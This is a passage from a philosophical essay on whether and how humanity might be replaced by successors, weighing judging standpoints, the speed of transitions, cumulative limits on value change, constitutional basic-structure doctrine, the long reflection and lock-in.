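The problem is worse if the choice also determines how many later people there are. Suppose that successors are easy to make, and that 800 billion of them replace 8 billion humans. If we leave out the people in between and weight the rest by headcount, the starters have less than 1 percent of the weight, and the transformed world scores 8.9. Anyone who wanted a different result could plan for a different number of successors. Adding the scores instead of averaging them doesn't help, because 800 billion beings who rated their world at 1 would outscore 8 billion who rated theirs at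 9. Counting only the people who will exist whatever we decide would give the successors no say about the world they would live in.

### The starters on a better day

Another option is to ask what the people at the start of the change would think if they were neither ignorant nor biased. Yudkowsky similarly asked which box Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was. This idealized standpoint would also help with the electricity customers, because they could try both services before choosing.

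Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealize a person, and that they may give different answers. The woman at the start of our hypothetical family loved her daughter, her church, the violin and the river. If we told her all the facts about the fortieth generation and gave her a quiet month to think, she might reject the final world. If she spent a year living as one of them, she might love it. If her mind grew for a thousand years in conversation with other people whose minds were growing too, she might hold some view that she couldn't now understand.

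Each result could plausibly count as what she would think if she were better informed. If she picks the method herself, the choice rests on her present judgement. If an improved version of her picks it, we first have to decide how to improve her. Carlsmith thinks that imagining our better selves can teach us a great deal, but that at some point we can't just discover what to become and have to decide it.

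If Paul is right, nobody can fully know what it is like to live as one of the successors without having a mind suited to that life. A woman with such a mind may also have acquired the successors' values, in which case she would be judging from the final standpoint. If we instead preserve her values by only describing the successors' life to her, she isn't fully informed.

The idealized standpoint is most useful when every method gives the same answer. If the woman would reject a world full of agony after the month, the year and the thousand years, we can be fairly confident that she wouldn't want it. We should be much less confident about whether she would mind the loss of the violin.

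### If no standpoint decides

Moral realists would say that this search for a judge was a mistake. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Chris Heathwood describes a "value-based" view on which our reasons come from objective facts about what is good or bad, never from our desires. Parfit (2001) likewise held that facts provide our reasons. On a view of this kind, a world in which nobody felt anything could be worthless even if all forty generations had approved of it, and a world the starters hated could still be wonderful.

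Realism fits several of these examples better than judging from any standpoint does. It explains why we side with the young socialist against his older self, but with the old landowner, who is kinder, against his younger self. It also fits the example of the fourteen-year-old, since Harman's argument requires that waiting would be better even though the mother will later reasonably prefer not to have waited.

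Realists can still consult the four judges, while accepting that any of them may be wrong. The successors can judge well whether their own lives are painful, but they are poor judges of the value of things they have never known. The starters know what those things are worth to them but little about what might replace them. Carlsmith points out that if careful reflection reveals the truth about value, a future that would horrify us even after such reflection really is horrifying. That gives realists a reason to care about the idealized standpoint, though they still need to know which kinds of reflection lead to the truth. Shiller and Panickssery could both be realists and still disagree about a world without humans. If the starters think a world without music is worse and the successors don't, a realist can say that one side is mistaken, but needs an argument about music to find out which.

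## Whether the speed of the transition matters

Suppose two transitions end in the same world, with the same successors living the same lives, but one takes 4 generations and the other takes 50. Anyone who prefers the slower one must base that preference on something that happens during the transition.

### How much change one life contains

We can call the distance from today's humans to their final successors 100 units and assume that people cover it at a steady pace, with 25 years to a generation. The fast transition then takes 100 years and the slow one takes 1,250.

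| | Fast transition | Slow transition |
|---|---|---|
| Change per generation | 25 units | 2 units |
| Change during an 80-year life | 80 | 6.4 |
| Change during a 1,000-year life | 100 | 80 |
| Change between the births of a 75-year-old and a 25-year-old | 50 | 4 |

Slowing the transition spares people with ordinary lifespans most of the upheaval. But somebody who lives for 1,000 years sees 80 units of change in the slow transition, the same as an 80-year-old sees in the fast one, because both the transition and the life last 12.5 times as long. The long-lived person has more time to get used to each unit, but still ends up just as far from the world they grew up in. Early in any transition, many people would want longer lives, so a society could slow the change down and then lose much of the benefit by abolishing ageing.

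Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that superhuman machines might destroy what we value. Hanson's reply, reproduced in the forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, focused on change per lifetime. He argued, as in his later posts, that their worry had little to do with machines. If change speeds up while lifespans stay the same or grow, people experience more change in their lifetimes, and older people have to share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. With the figures above, people born 50 years apart differ by 50 units in the fast transition and 4 in the slow one, so Hanson would expect much more conflict in the fast one.

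The number of units can't be the whole explanation, though. Readers of the post objected that past generations mostly disagreed about things like which god to worship, and rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. If successors became slightly more willing to kill us, that would matter more than a complete change of religion.

Some people told Hanson that AI is a special case because it might change faster than other descendants. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than how fast events pass for the creatures experiencing them. Suppose a digital mind runs a thousand times as fast as a brain, and all 100 units of change take one calendar year. The digital mind experiences that year as 1,000 years, so it sees only 8 units of change in any 80 years of its own time, while a human sees all 100 units in a single year.

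Hanson is surely right that calendar time does not matter in itself. But the same transition is slow for the digital minds and sudden for the humans, so we have to decide whose experience counts. It would be strange to measure the pace only by the experience of the minds that are taking over.

### Losses along the way

A slower transition may reduce the total harm to people who live through it, or it may only divide the same harm among more of them. A transition involving 100 units of change could take 4 generations, with 25 units each, or 50 generations, with 2 units each. If the strain on a generation is proportional to the change it lives through, and generations are the same size, the total strain is the same either way. Slowness reduces the total only if large changes are disproportionately hard to bear. If strain rises with the square of the change, for example, the fast transition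 produces 4 × 625 = 2,500 units of strain and the slow one only 50 × 4 = 200.

In work, one large change probably does more harm than a series of small ones. A bookkeeper can learn a new program every few years, but may never recover if the whole trade disappears in a single year. A transition that starts slowly can also end abruptly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which AI improves smoothly. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce the human share of their workforce. Under others, the industry splits into all-human and all-machine firms, and the human firms vanish once machine production becomes cheaper. An economy can move from the first pattern to the second, so unemployment may rise slowly for years and then jump.

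People can also lose their projects and company in a fast transition. A conductor who spends thirty years building up an orchestra sees 30 units of change in the fast transition, and her audience may lose interest before she retires. In the slow one she sees 2.4 units, and the orchestra can outlive her. If she doesn't change while everyone else does, in the fast transition she will have little in common with children born when she is 80, but in the slow one she could probably still make them laugh.

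Speed matters most when it determines whether people die early. Once a transition lasts a little longer than the longest human life, extending it saves no more lives, so this reason for slowness counts against a one-year transition but hardly at all against a four-generation one. A slow transition can still be unsafe, since a government could quietly shorten some people's lives every year for 1,250 years.

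If people are converted rather than left to grow old, someone might think that a slow conversion preserves them and a quick one kills them. Many who would refuse to have their brains destroyed, scanned and copied would accept something like Moravec's layer-by-layer surgery, spread over years. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues that this preference makes no sense. Even replacement in place shifts things by tens of microns, so it involves some movement, as building a copy across the room does. The paper likewise argues that any dividing line between slow and instantaneous replacement would be hard to defend, and that we had no particular reason to think identity depended on the rate.

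It is hard to say how slow the replacement must be for someone to survive it, but that proves little. In the paradox of the heap, no exact number of grains marks where a heap begins, but a heap still differs from a single grain. A stronger argument that speed doesn't matter is that it is hard to see how replacing the same cells with the same parts could kill someone in ten minutes but preserve them over ten years. This doesn't show that either procedure is safe, and someone who is certain that the instant one is fatal should conclude that the slow one is too.

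### Time to learn, to notice and to teach

Slow change gives people more time to learn to live well with each step. They can build clinics, rewrite laws and find out which schools work before the next one. But slow change also gives them more time to lower their standards and forget how things were, so it makes people more likely to adapt well but doesn't guarantee it.

The advantage of a slow transition is clearer for correcting mistakes. Suppose a new way of raising children does harm that shows up only 50 years later. In the fast transition, society has moved another 50 units by then, half the whole distance. In the slow one it has moved only 4, so most of what people would need to repair the damage probably still exists.

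People who study AI make a similar point about "gradual takeoff", the view that AI will improve continuously and visibly from human level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that on this view the change would take years, giving people time to observe progress, develop safety measures and adapt governance. It also warns that AI could advance faster than governments can keep up, even if the wider economy changes slowly. The extra time therefore helps only if the institutions responsible can respond faster than AI advances.

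Overlap lets the old and the new teach each other, and each speed has a different advantage. In the slow transition, a 75-year-old violinist and a 25-year-old pupil are only 4 units apart, so the lessons should go well. But the violinist will never meet anyone much further along, and her knowledge has to pass through dozens of other teachers to reach the end of the transition. In the fast transition, she might live to meet people 80 units from where she began. They may find her music baffling, but they can ask her about it, and she can learn what they love instead.

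### Judging the process apart from the outcome

Speed might still seem unimportant beside the disappearance of humanity. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. Two people can agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be bad but disagree about why. One might object only to the suffering and early deaths, while the other also thinks it a loss, perhaps a much greater one, that future people will never exist.

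Torres illustrates the disagreement with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because killing everybody also destroys everything of value that humanity might have gone on to achieve. Someone who objects only to Going Extinct thinks the badness stops rising when the last human dies, whereas Parfit thought it suddenly became far greater at that point.

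The pace of a transition changes a great deal about Going Extinct. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) lists four possible objections to extinction: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who judges acts by whether people could reasonably reject the principles that allow them. On this view, speed matters only because of the harm it does to living people. A little more than a century is enough for everyone now alive to die of old age, so the case for going any slower would rest on preventing distress.

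For someone who cares about Being Extinct, a slow transition is better only because it postpones that state. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years. The slow transition adds 1,150 years, about 0.01 percent of that time. Even if the population stayed at Sagan's level and remained fully human throughout, the extra years would add only about 58 billion people. Anyone who thinks the loss of those 500 trillion future people is the main problem should object to the two transitions almost equally.

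Torres points out that many futurists count our successors as human even if they aren't biological. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without "human extinction" having occurred. A slow transition makes this definition feel natural, because nobody at any stage would stop calling their own children human. But the definition applies equally to successors who replace us within a year, so it gives no reason to prefer a slow transition.

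On another view, the speed of the transition matters a good deal from a personal point of view but not from an impersonal one. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that, considered impersonally, it doesn't matter when humanity disappears. Lenman nevertheless finds reasonable the ordinary wish for successors who will think about us and our work, much as people want children so as to leave behind something they value. But it would be wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they would suffer, merely to have someone come after us.

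Lenman writes about when humanity ends rather than how quickly something replaces it, but his reasoning also applies to speed. A composer in the last generations wants listeners who can understand her symphony. She will probably have them if the next generation is 2 units away, but may not if it is 25 units away. A slow transition would therefore give nearly everyone successors who understand them. It would not help the first composer's hope that the last listeners will understand her, but on Lenman's view such distant hopes have no greater claim on us.

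### Cohen's conservatism

Cohen (2011) offers the best reason to think that destroying something could be wrong apart from the pain it causes. *Rescuing conservatism* defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when they could be replaced with something better. On this view, we should value a thing as the particular thing it is, not merely for the amount of value it contains. We may also value a thing because of its special relation to us.

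Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and could have made an even more beautiful *Eve* by destroying it. Cohen would keep *David*. A great enough improvement can outweigh the bias, but even then we should regret what we have lost. Cohen applied the idea to human beings, and suspected that even our bad traits, such as envy, are part of a package worth preserving.

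This seems to favour slow succession over fast, but Cohen's example of a bad change is a slow one. He describes a man who has spent some time replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls this "surely a ghastly scenario". Pugh and colleagues argue that gradualness is neither necessary nor sufficient for respecting what already exists. Putting up a beautiful but incongruous glass tower in the main quad of All Souls, an old Oxford college, would be no better if it were done slowly, and installing electricity unobtrusively would do no harm even if it took only a week.

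They call a change "organic" if it keeps enough continuity of form and function that it doesn't break our sense of shared history with the thing. They admit that the idea is hard to define precisely, and leave open whether some radical changes can be organic only if they are slow. If so, those changes would have to be slow to be respectful, but a slow replacement of humanity could still fail to be organic.

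Their treatment of *David* even suggests a conservative worry about slowness. Suppose Michelangelo had enough material to make *Eve* without touching *David*, and then immediately wanted to break up *Eve* for something better. We would mind this much less than breaking up *David*, because *Eve* would have no history yet. In a fast transition, most intermediate ways of life would be like the new *Eve*, and would disappear before anyone had grown fond of them. In a slow one, each could last for centuries, long enough for people to cherish it as we cherish *David*, before the next step removed it.

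Unlike Cohen, Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that the reason to conserve things is that people become attached to what forms part of their lives, and severing those attachments is painful. This makes conservatism look much more like a concern about the harm done by a transition. It also strongly favours a slow transition, since a society could wait until everyone who loved the violin had died and then let violins disappear without hurting anyone. Cohen's version doesn't permit this so easily, because a valuable thing is still the particular valuable thing it was even when nobody loves it. A follower of Cohen can therefore object to a slow transition more easily than a follower of Quigley can.

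### Comfortable speeds

Some disagreement about pace may come down to temperament. A forum post imagined two people with different moral outlooks, Mundane Mandy and Galaxy-brain Gavin, and proposed giving Mandy everything within a billion light years and Gavin the rest of the reachable universe. One commenter, who fit neither description, didn't want anyone to limit the destination artificially, but also didn't want to go too fast, lose important things, cut lives short or make people grow up faster than they would like. The commenter suggested that people between Mandy and Gavin might differ mainly in their "comfortable speed", and that each region of space could go to people who like a similar pace.

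The proposal raises practical questions that arguments about the final world leave out. For instance, the commenter asked how much help society owes people who would rather wait for the second generation of uploading technology, and how much consensus society needs before choosing a path.

Letting each family move at its own pace works less well for people who live together. Suppose the whole transition covers 100 units, and comfortable speeds range from 1 to 25 units per generation. If everyone moves at the slowest person's pace, the transition takes 100 generations, or 2,500 years. If each family moves at its own pace, the fastest families finish in four generations, when the slowest have moved 4 units. The two groups are then 96 units apart and still live on the same streets. The cautious families would avoid a large gap between parents and children but face one with their neighbours,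 which is hard to avoid until people can live in separate regions.

### The case against going slowly

Delay can harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a treatment to stop ageing becomes possible at unit 50. The fast transition reaches that point in 50 years and the slow one in 625. At the current rate of about 60 million deaths a year, about 35 billion more people would die before the treatment arrived in the slow transition, most of them from ageing. Cohen's conservatism gives no obvious reason to accept these deaths. Pugh and colleagues argue that it supports extending life, because this conserves people who already exist.

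The best reply is that different parts of the transition can move at different speeds. People could hurry the cure and change what they care about more slowly. That works as long as the cure doesn't depend on the other changes, though longer lives would also mean more change per lifetime.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow progress until somebody knew how to build machines with stable, desirable goals. Hanson admitted that the proposal deserved consideration, but he was wary of the concentration of power it would need and compared it to totalitarian rulers sacrificing economic growth to keep political control. The reply in the forum post was that rushing ahead also determines what our successors will be like, so speed doesn't leave them any freer of our influence. Hanson's practical worry remains, though, because holding everyone to the slow pace for 1,250 years would take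 an authority that lasted about as long, and its own aims might drift.

Slow harm also provokes less resistance, partly because people notice gradual change less. In July 2026 The Nation introduced an article by Torres by saying that many of us are growing inured to the push to digitise the world, including humanity. According to Jedlička, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh predicts an accumulation of lesser harms from AI instead of one abrupt disaster. In such a process, as in gradual disempowerment, people might never all have the same reason to protest at the same time. A change of 25 units in a generation would be miserable, but people would probably resist it while they still remembered what they were losing.

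A slow transition is more likely to pass a point of no return unnoticed, because each generation sees only a small part of the change. Suppose people can't go back after unit 30. The fast transition gets there in 30 years, when every middle-aged person remembers the beginning and can say how much has changed. The slow one gets there in year 375, when nobody with an ordinary lifespan has seen more than about 6 units, and the step to unit 30 looks much like the step to 29. Only someone alive since the start could say from memory how far the change had gone, and they would have borne more of it than anyone else.

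## Limits on cumulative change

People too young to remember the start of a slow transition would have to rely on records and rules to judge how much had changed. Most everyday rules compare a new state only with the one before it, so fishers who carefully follow such rules can still empty a bay. A cumulative limit compares the present state with a fixed starting point. It is the simplest of several devices that might let a society change gradually without reaching an outcome it never wanted.

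### Measuring from the start

Suppose each generation of a village takes a fifth of the fish remaining in its bay, but a rule says the stock may never fall below half the number recorded in a logbook in the first year. The third generation leaves 51 percent of the original stock, which the rule allows. The fourth would leave 41 percent, so it has to take less, even though its fishers want no larger share than their parents took. Because the rule relies on the logbook rather than on memory, it works even after people's idea of a normal stock has shifted.

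A society could limit changes in values in the same way, if it could measure them. In the arrow model, it could forbid anyone to differ by more than 30 degrees from the first generation. A society under steady pressure would reach that limit in three steps of 10 degrees, much sooner than one that turned at random. The rule would therefore stop people soonest under steady pressure, where small steps protect them least.

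The limit also has to be in the right place. If the self-torturer resolved only that he would never be worse off than at the start, he could go on to setting 400 on the earlier figures, which is 300 past the setting that suited him best. People may also measure the wrong thing. A society that recorded only the share of artificial tissue in people's bodies would never notice that an implant had dulled their grief. A cap on total change can also block good changes. A society might use up its 30 degrees on fashions and have none left to end a cruel practice when somebody makes a good argument against it.

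A record is useful only if its readers understand it, and by the thirtieth generation people might use "music" for something the first would have called noise. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a way to avoid this problem. A government uses an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce a constitution and stores copies of the AGI, which is an AI that can do any intellectual work people can. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. The original would read the old record correctly, but it would have missed every argument made since. It therefore could not tell growth from corruption, just as Yudkowsky's Americans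 of 1800 could not if they were shown the year 2000.

### A cap that a larger majority can lift

A fixed limit blocks good changes as well as bad ones, so a society might make large cumulative changes harder to approve instead of forbidding them. A simple majority could approve any step that stayed within 30 degrees of the start, and anything beyond that would need three-quarters of the vote. This addresses people's tolerance for small changes, which Volokh describes. The fourth step is as small as the third, but because it needs the larger majority, opponents have a particular vote to contest and nobody can fairly call them petty.

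Like Gandhi's fence, though, the cap depends on people whose views have already shifted. If nine voters in ten welcomed the first three steps, three-quarters will probably welcome the fourth. Requiring a larger majority protects people much better in a divided society than in one where most people's views have shifted together.

A supermajority rule offers even less protection if one side can create voters. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future, but they acknowledge that letting AIs vote would be a problem, because people can produce them cheaply and tune their preferences. Suppose there are 8 billion voters, 40 percent of them want to lift the cap, and lifting it takes 75 percent. The 3.2 billion supporters could win by creating 11.2 billion new voters who agreed with them. Goldstein and Salib suggest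 limiting AIs' share of the total vote or how fast they reproduce, and protecting these limits from ordinary majorities, as the American Bill of Rights protects free speech.

They also explain why people might agree to a cap. If rigging the vote takes a lot of resources and nobody knows who would win the contest, every side has a reason to want a rule against it. This favors adopting a cap early, because a group that already expects to win has much less reason to accept one.

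### The basic structure of India's constitution

India's Parliament can amend the constitution by following a special procedure set out in Article 368. In *Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalvaru and Ors. Vs. State of Kerala and Anr* (1973), the Supreme Court of India rejected the view that if every amendment follows this procedure, the resulting constitution must be valid, however little it resembles the original. That view is the transmission principle applied to law.

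In 1970 Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, went to court to defend his rights, including his right to property, against the state's land reforms. While the case was pending, India's Parliament passed amendments confirming that it could change any part of the constitution and shielding Kerala's land laws from challenge. The judges split seven to six, according to LegalFly's *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala (1973)*. The majority held that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. They reasoned in part that an amended constitution is still the same constitution, so a power to amend can't include a power to abolish.

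Each generation might have the right to alter humanity but not to end it. Parents could edit genes and accept implants, but it would be wrong to remove certain features, such as the capacity to feel or the ability to refuse the next step, even if people were willing. Consent, adaptation and care would still matter, but they would not be enough to make every step acceptable.

The analogy is weaker on where the limit comes from. Parliament gets its amending power from the constitution, so judges could ask how far that power extended. No document gives parents the power to have children, so there is no text to consult about its limits. Anyone who wanted to protect the basic structure of humanity would have to argue for each feature they included. Even the Indian judges found this hard. Chief Justice Sikri named democracy, secularism, federalism, the separation of powers and the supremacy of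 the constitution, and other judges in the majority gave somewhat different lists.

Features can also wear away without anyone removing them. In 1951 India's Parliament created the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that courts could not strike down for violating fundamental rights. It began with thirteen laws and grew to more than 280, a few at a time. A bench under Chief Justice Sabharwal eventually held that judges could test laws added after 24 April 1973, the date of the Kesavananda ruling, against the basic structure. That date gave the court a clear baseline, but laws added earlier kept their protection.

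### Keeping a way back

A society can set any of these limits in the wrong place, but the mistake matters much less if the society can undo it. Goldstein and Salib make this ability to correct mistakes a central argument for democracy. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance. These advantages don't help with a decision that nobody can reverse.

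A chance to refuse each step, like the one Moravec's patient had, is not enough. A stricter rule would require that people at any stage be able to return to the starting state within, say, a lifetime. The fifth generation could then use machines to have children, but it would have to keep the ability to have them without machines.

People lose abilities that they don't use. If nobody has delivered a baby for three hundred years, it would be risky for parents to rely on a clinic's written instructions for midwives. A society that wants to be able to return to its earlier way of life therefore needs some towns where people still live that way. Their residents could answer questions that written records can't, and the towns would also help the society judge whether everyone else had adapted well.

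Towns kept unchanged as a fixed point of comparison would have trouble lasting. A town that stopped people from leaving to prevent change would imprison them and raise its children as exhibits. If it let everyone leave, it might empty, although most young Amish people choose to be baptised into their community. But the Amish also adopt some new technology, so they can't serve as a fixed comparison. The towns would also need protection from their neighbours. MacAskill notes that when defence is much easier than attack, even weak groups can hold on to what they have. Without that advantage, the old way of life would last only as long as the more powerful population chose to leave it alone.

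Reversibility is not always good. Few people would want the abolition of slavery to be easy to undo, for example. A rule favoring reversibility makes most sense for steps whose value is still in doubt.

### Voting on the direction

Ullmann-Margalit's drifting emigrant never decided to emigrate because he made only smaller decisions, such as those about leases and furniture. A society could avoid a similar drift by voting regularly on the whole change. Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after 19 years is the best-known version of the idea, but a vote on succession would have to cover more than the latest law. Voters would see what people were like at the start, what they are like now and where the trend leads, and would choose whether to continue.

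Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) similarly recommends that major new laws and institutions in the age of advanced AI expire unless people reauthorise them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The member countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join.

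The essay adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a period of calendar time. This would help minds that run fast but create difficulties for everyone else. If digital minds ran a thousand times as fast as brains and voted every 20 of their own years, humans would face a vote about once a week.

If permission for each change expires unless people vote to renew it, silence no longer counts as assent, but renewal can become a habit. The US Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act in 2001, then renewed those parts for well over a decade. Earlier changes may also lead people to approve later ones, so the early votes would be the strongest evidence of assent. If the changes are irreversible, a vote against renewal can only prevent further change.

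### Waiting until people have thought

Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection", an extended period in which humanity would work out what is worth having before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. It would begin once people were reasonably safe from catastrophe. The proposal suits the problem in the Gandhi example, since people would do this thinking before taking any pill that changed what they wanted.

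Estimates of how long the long reflection would take vary enormously. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's suggestion of "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's of perhaps a million years. More recently, some people have come to expect AI to complete it in months. Stefan Torges, in a November 2026 article for Forethought, argues that this confuses learning, the discovery of facts and arguments, with what he calls becoming, in which people change what they value and how they decide. AI can greatly speed up learning but can do much less for becoming. Suppose an AI simulated a man's future and told him that, after enough thought, he would want to fill the universe with a certain crystal. He still wouldn't want to, because he would have learned the conclusion without going through the process that changed his values.

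He could defer to the simulated self, but Torges points out that this would give authority over the future to someone separated from him by thousands of years of reflection. In this case, as in a slow reflection, people could endorse each step without endorsing the endpoint. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and in the arrow model 400 random turns of 10 degrees leave almost no agreement with the first generation. A long reflection would keep options open, but the first generation might not have trusted the people who eventually chose among them.

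Goldstein and Salib raise a more practical objection. At 3 percent annual growth, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, which brings radical change. A society that wanted to reflect for 200 years before such change would have to prevent it, perhaps by banning AI development and the settlement of space. If proponents of this reflection don't mean to prevent change, Goldstein and Salib suspect that the proposal describes what liberal societies already do, since people there have argued about values for centuries.

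The second half of this argument is less convincing. Liberal societies argue constantly, but they don't wait for the argument to finish before they act. Ord and MacAskill add the wait. Banning only irreversible steps would also allow a good deal of growth, but would still be expensive if most of the growth came from AI and space.

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests how a society unwilling to wait for centuries might begin. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month, after which its leaders might see that they need another month, and then several more. Or delegates from every country could spend a month on a constitution and adopt a temporary one for a year. Each decision to continue would draw on what people had learned since the last one. This is an argument from small steps in favour of caution, and it has an advantage over the argument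 for succession because people who come to regret a pause can end it.

### Lock-in

Each of these devices could also preserve a disaster. In early 1861 the US Congress passed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress interfere with slavery in the states. Several states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Under a cumulative limit measured from a slaveholding society, abolition would have counted as a large and dangerous departure. A list of protected features could also have blocked abolition, since most slaveholders would have put slavery on it.

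The technical term for this worry is lock-in. Under the definition Forethought takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature of society is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in society could still change, for example through endless cycles of boom and bust. Succession without limits can also cause lock-in, so critics of limits can't avoid it merely by rejecting them. When the last people able to have human children die, their deaths settle whether there will be humans in the far future.

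Lock-in can also come gradually. Suppose the leaders of a world government are secure for 10 years, use that time to become secure for the next 20, and then use those 20 to become secure for the next 40. After ten such rounds they have ruled for more than ten thousand years, though at the start they could plan only a decade ahead. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and the renewable pause is the benign version of it. He adds that decent people might be tempted to fix their values permanently, because it might seem reckless to leave open the chance that fascists would take over later.

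Goldstein and Salib think the danger of values becoming fixed is smaller than it looks, because Finnveden and colleagues' argument relies on a single institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one. This is a fair reply to fears of a world dictator, but not to MacAskill's concern about parents. If people could choose their children's preferences precisely, each family might pass on the moral opinions of its time, and those opinions could last without any central power.

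### Limits on how change happens

A society could perhaps avoid preserving its mistakes by limiting how its values change rather than which values it adopts. Later people could adopt any values they liked, provided that they argued openly, nobody manipulated anyone, and those affected had real power to stop the change. The 2026 handoff proposal by Bentham's Bulldog is similar in that it requires the AIs to be willing to revise their values.

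A rule about process handles the example of slavery much better than a limit on content does. Slavery could not have survived open argument if enslaved people had taken part and had the power to stop it. But slaveholders did argue openly among themselves, leaving out the people whose objections mattered most. A rule about process protects only the people included as participants, and whom to include is a question about values that someone has to settle at the start.

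Limits on how change happens, rather than on what changes, do not rule out every bad outcome. People could debate each change honestly and still drift over many generations, because competition can push them without manipulating them. A change could also damage the process itself, for example if an implant made people more agreeable and less inclined to object. A society that relied on process would therefore still need to protect some human traits, including the capacity to feel and to disagree. This list would be much shorter than the opinions of any one generation, and mistakes in it would do less harm than freezing a whole way of life, but it could not guarantee that practices such as music survived.

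### Why limits fade and why some last

A limit on change lasts only as long as later people apply it. Americans wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution in 1919 and repealed it fourteen years later through the same demanding amendment process. MacAskill gives three reasons why past attempts to control the future weakened: the people who made them died, they could not choose the values of the next generation, and they had no institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes.

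Most of the limits that lasted gave later people their own reasons to keep them. The values in the United States constitution have survived for well over two centuries in a modified form, partly because people could amend and reinterpret them. It also helps if many separate groups would have to cooperate to remove a limit. The Indian doctrine has a further protection, because the Supreme Court treats the limit on Parliament's power to amend as part of the basic structure. Parliament declared in 1976 that this power had no limit, and the court struck the declaration down in 1980 on that ground. This worked only because governments kept obeying the court.

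New technology could remove all three of MacAskill's reasons. Rulers might live indefinitely, AI systems might enforce their wishes, and people might design children who never wanted to change the rules. Designing children this way would make a limit on change almost unbreakable, but a society that banned manipulation could not do it, even to protect that ban.
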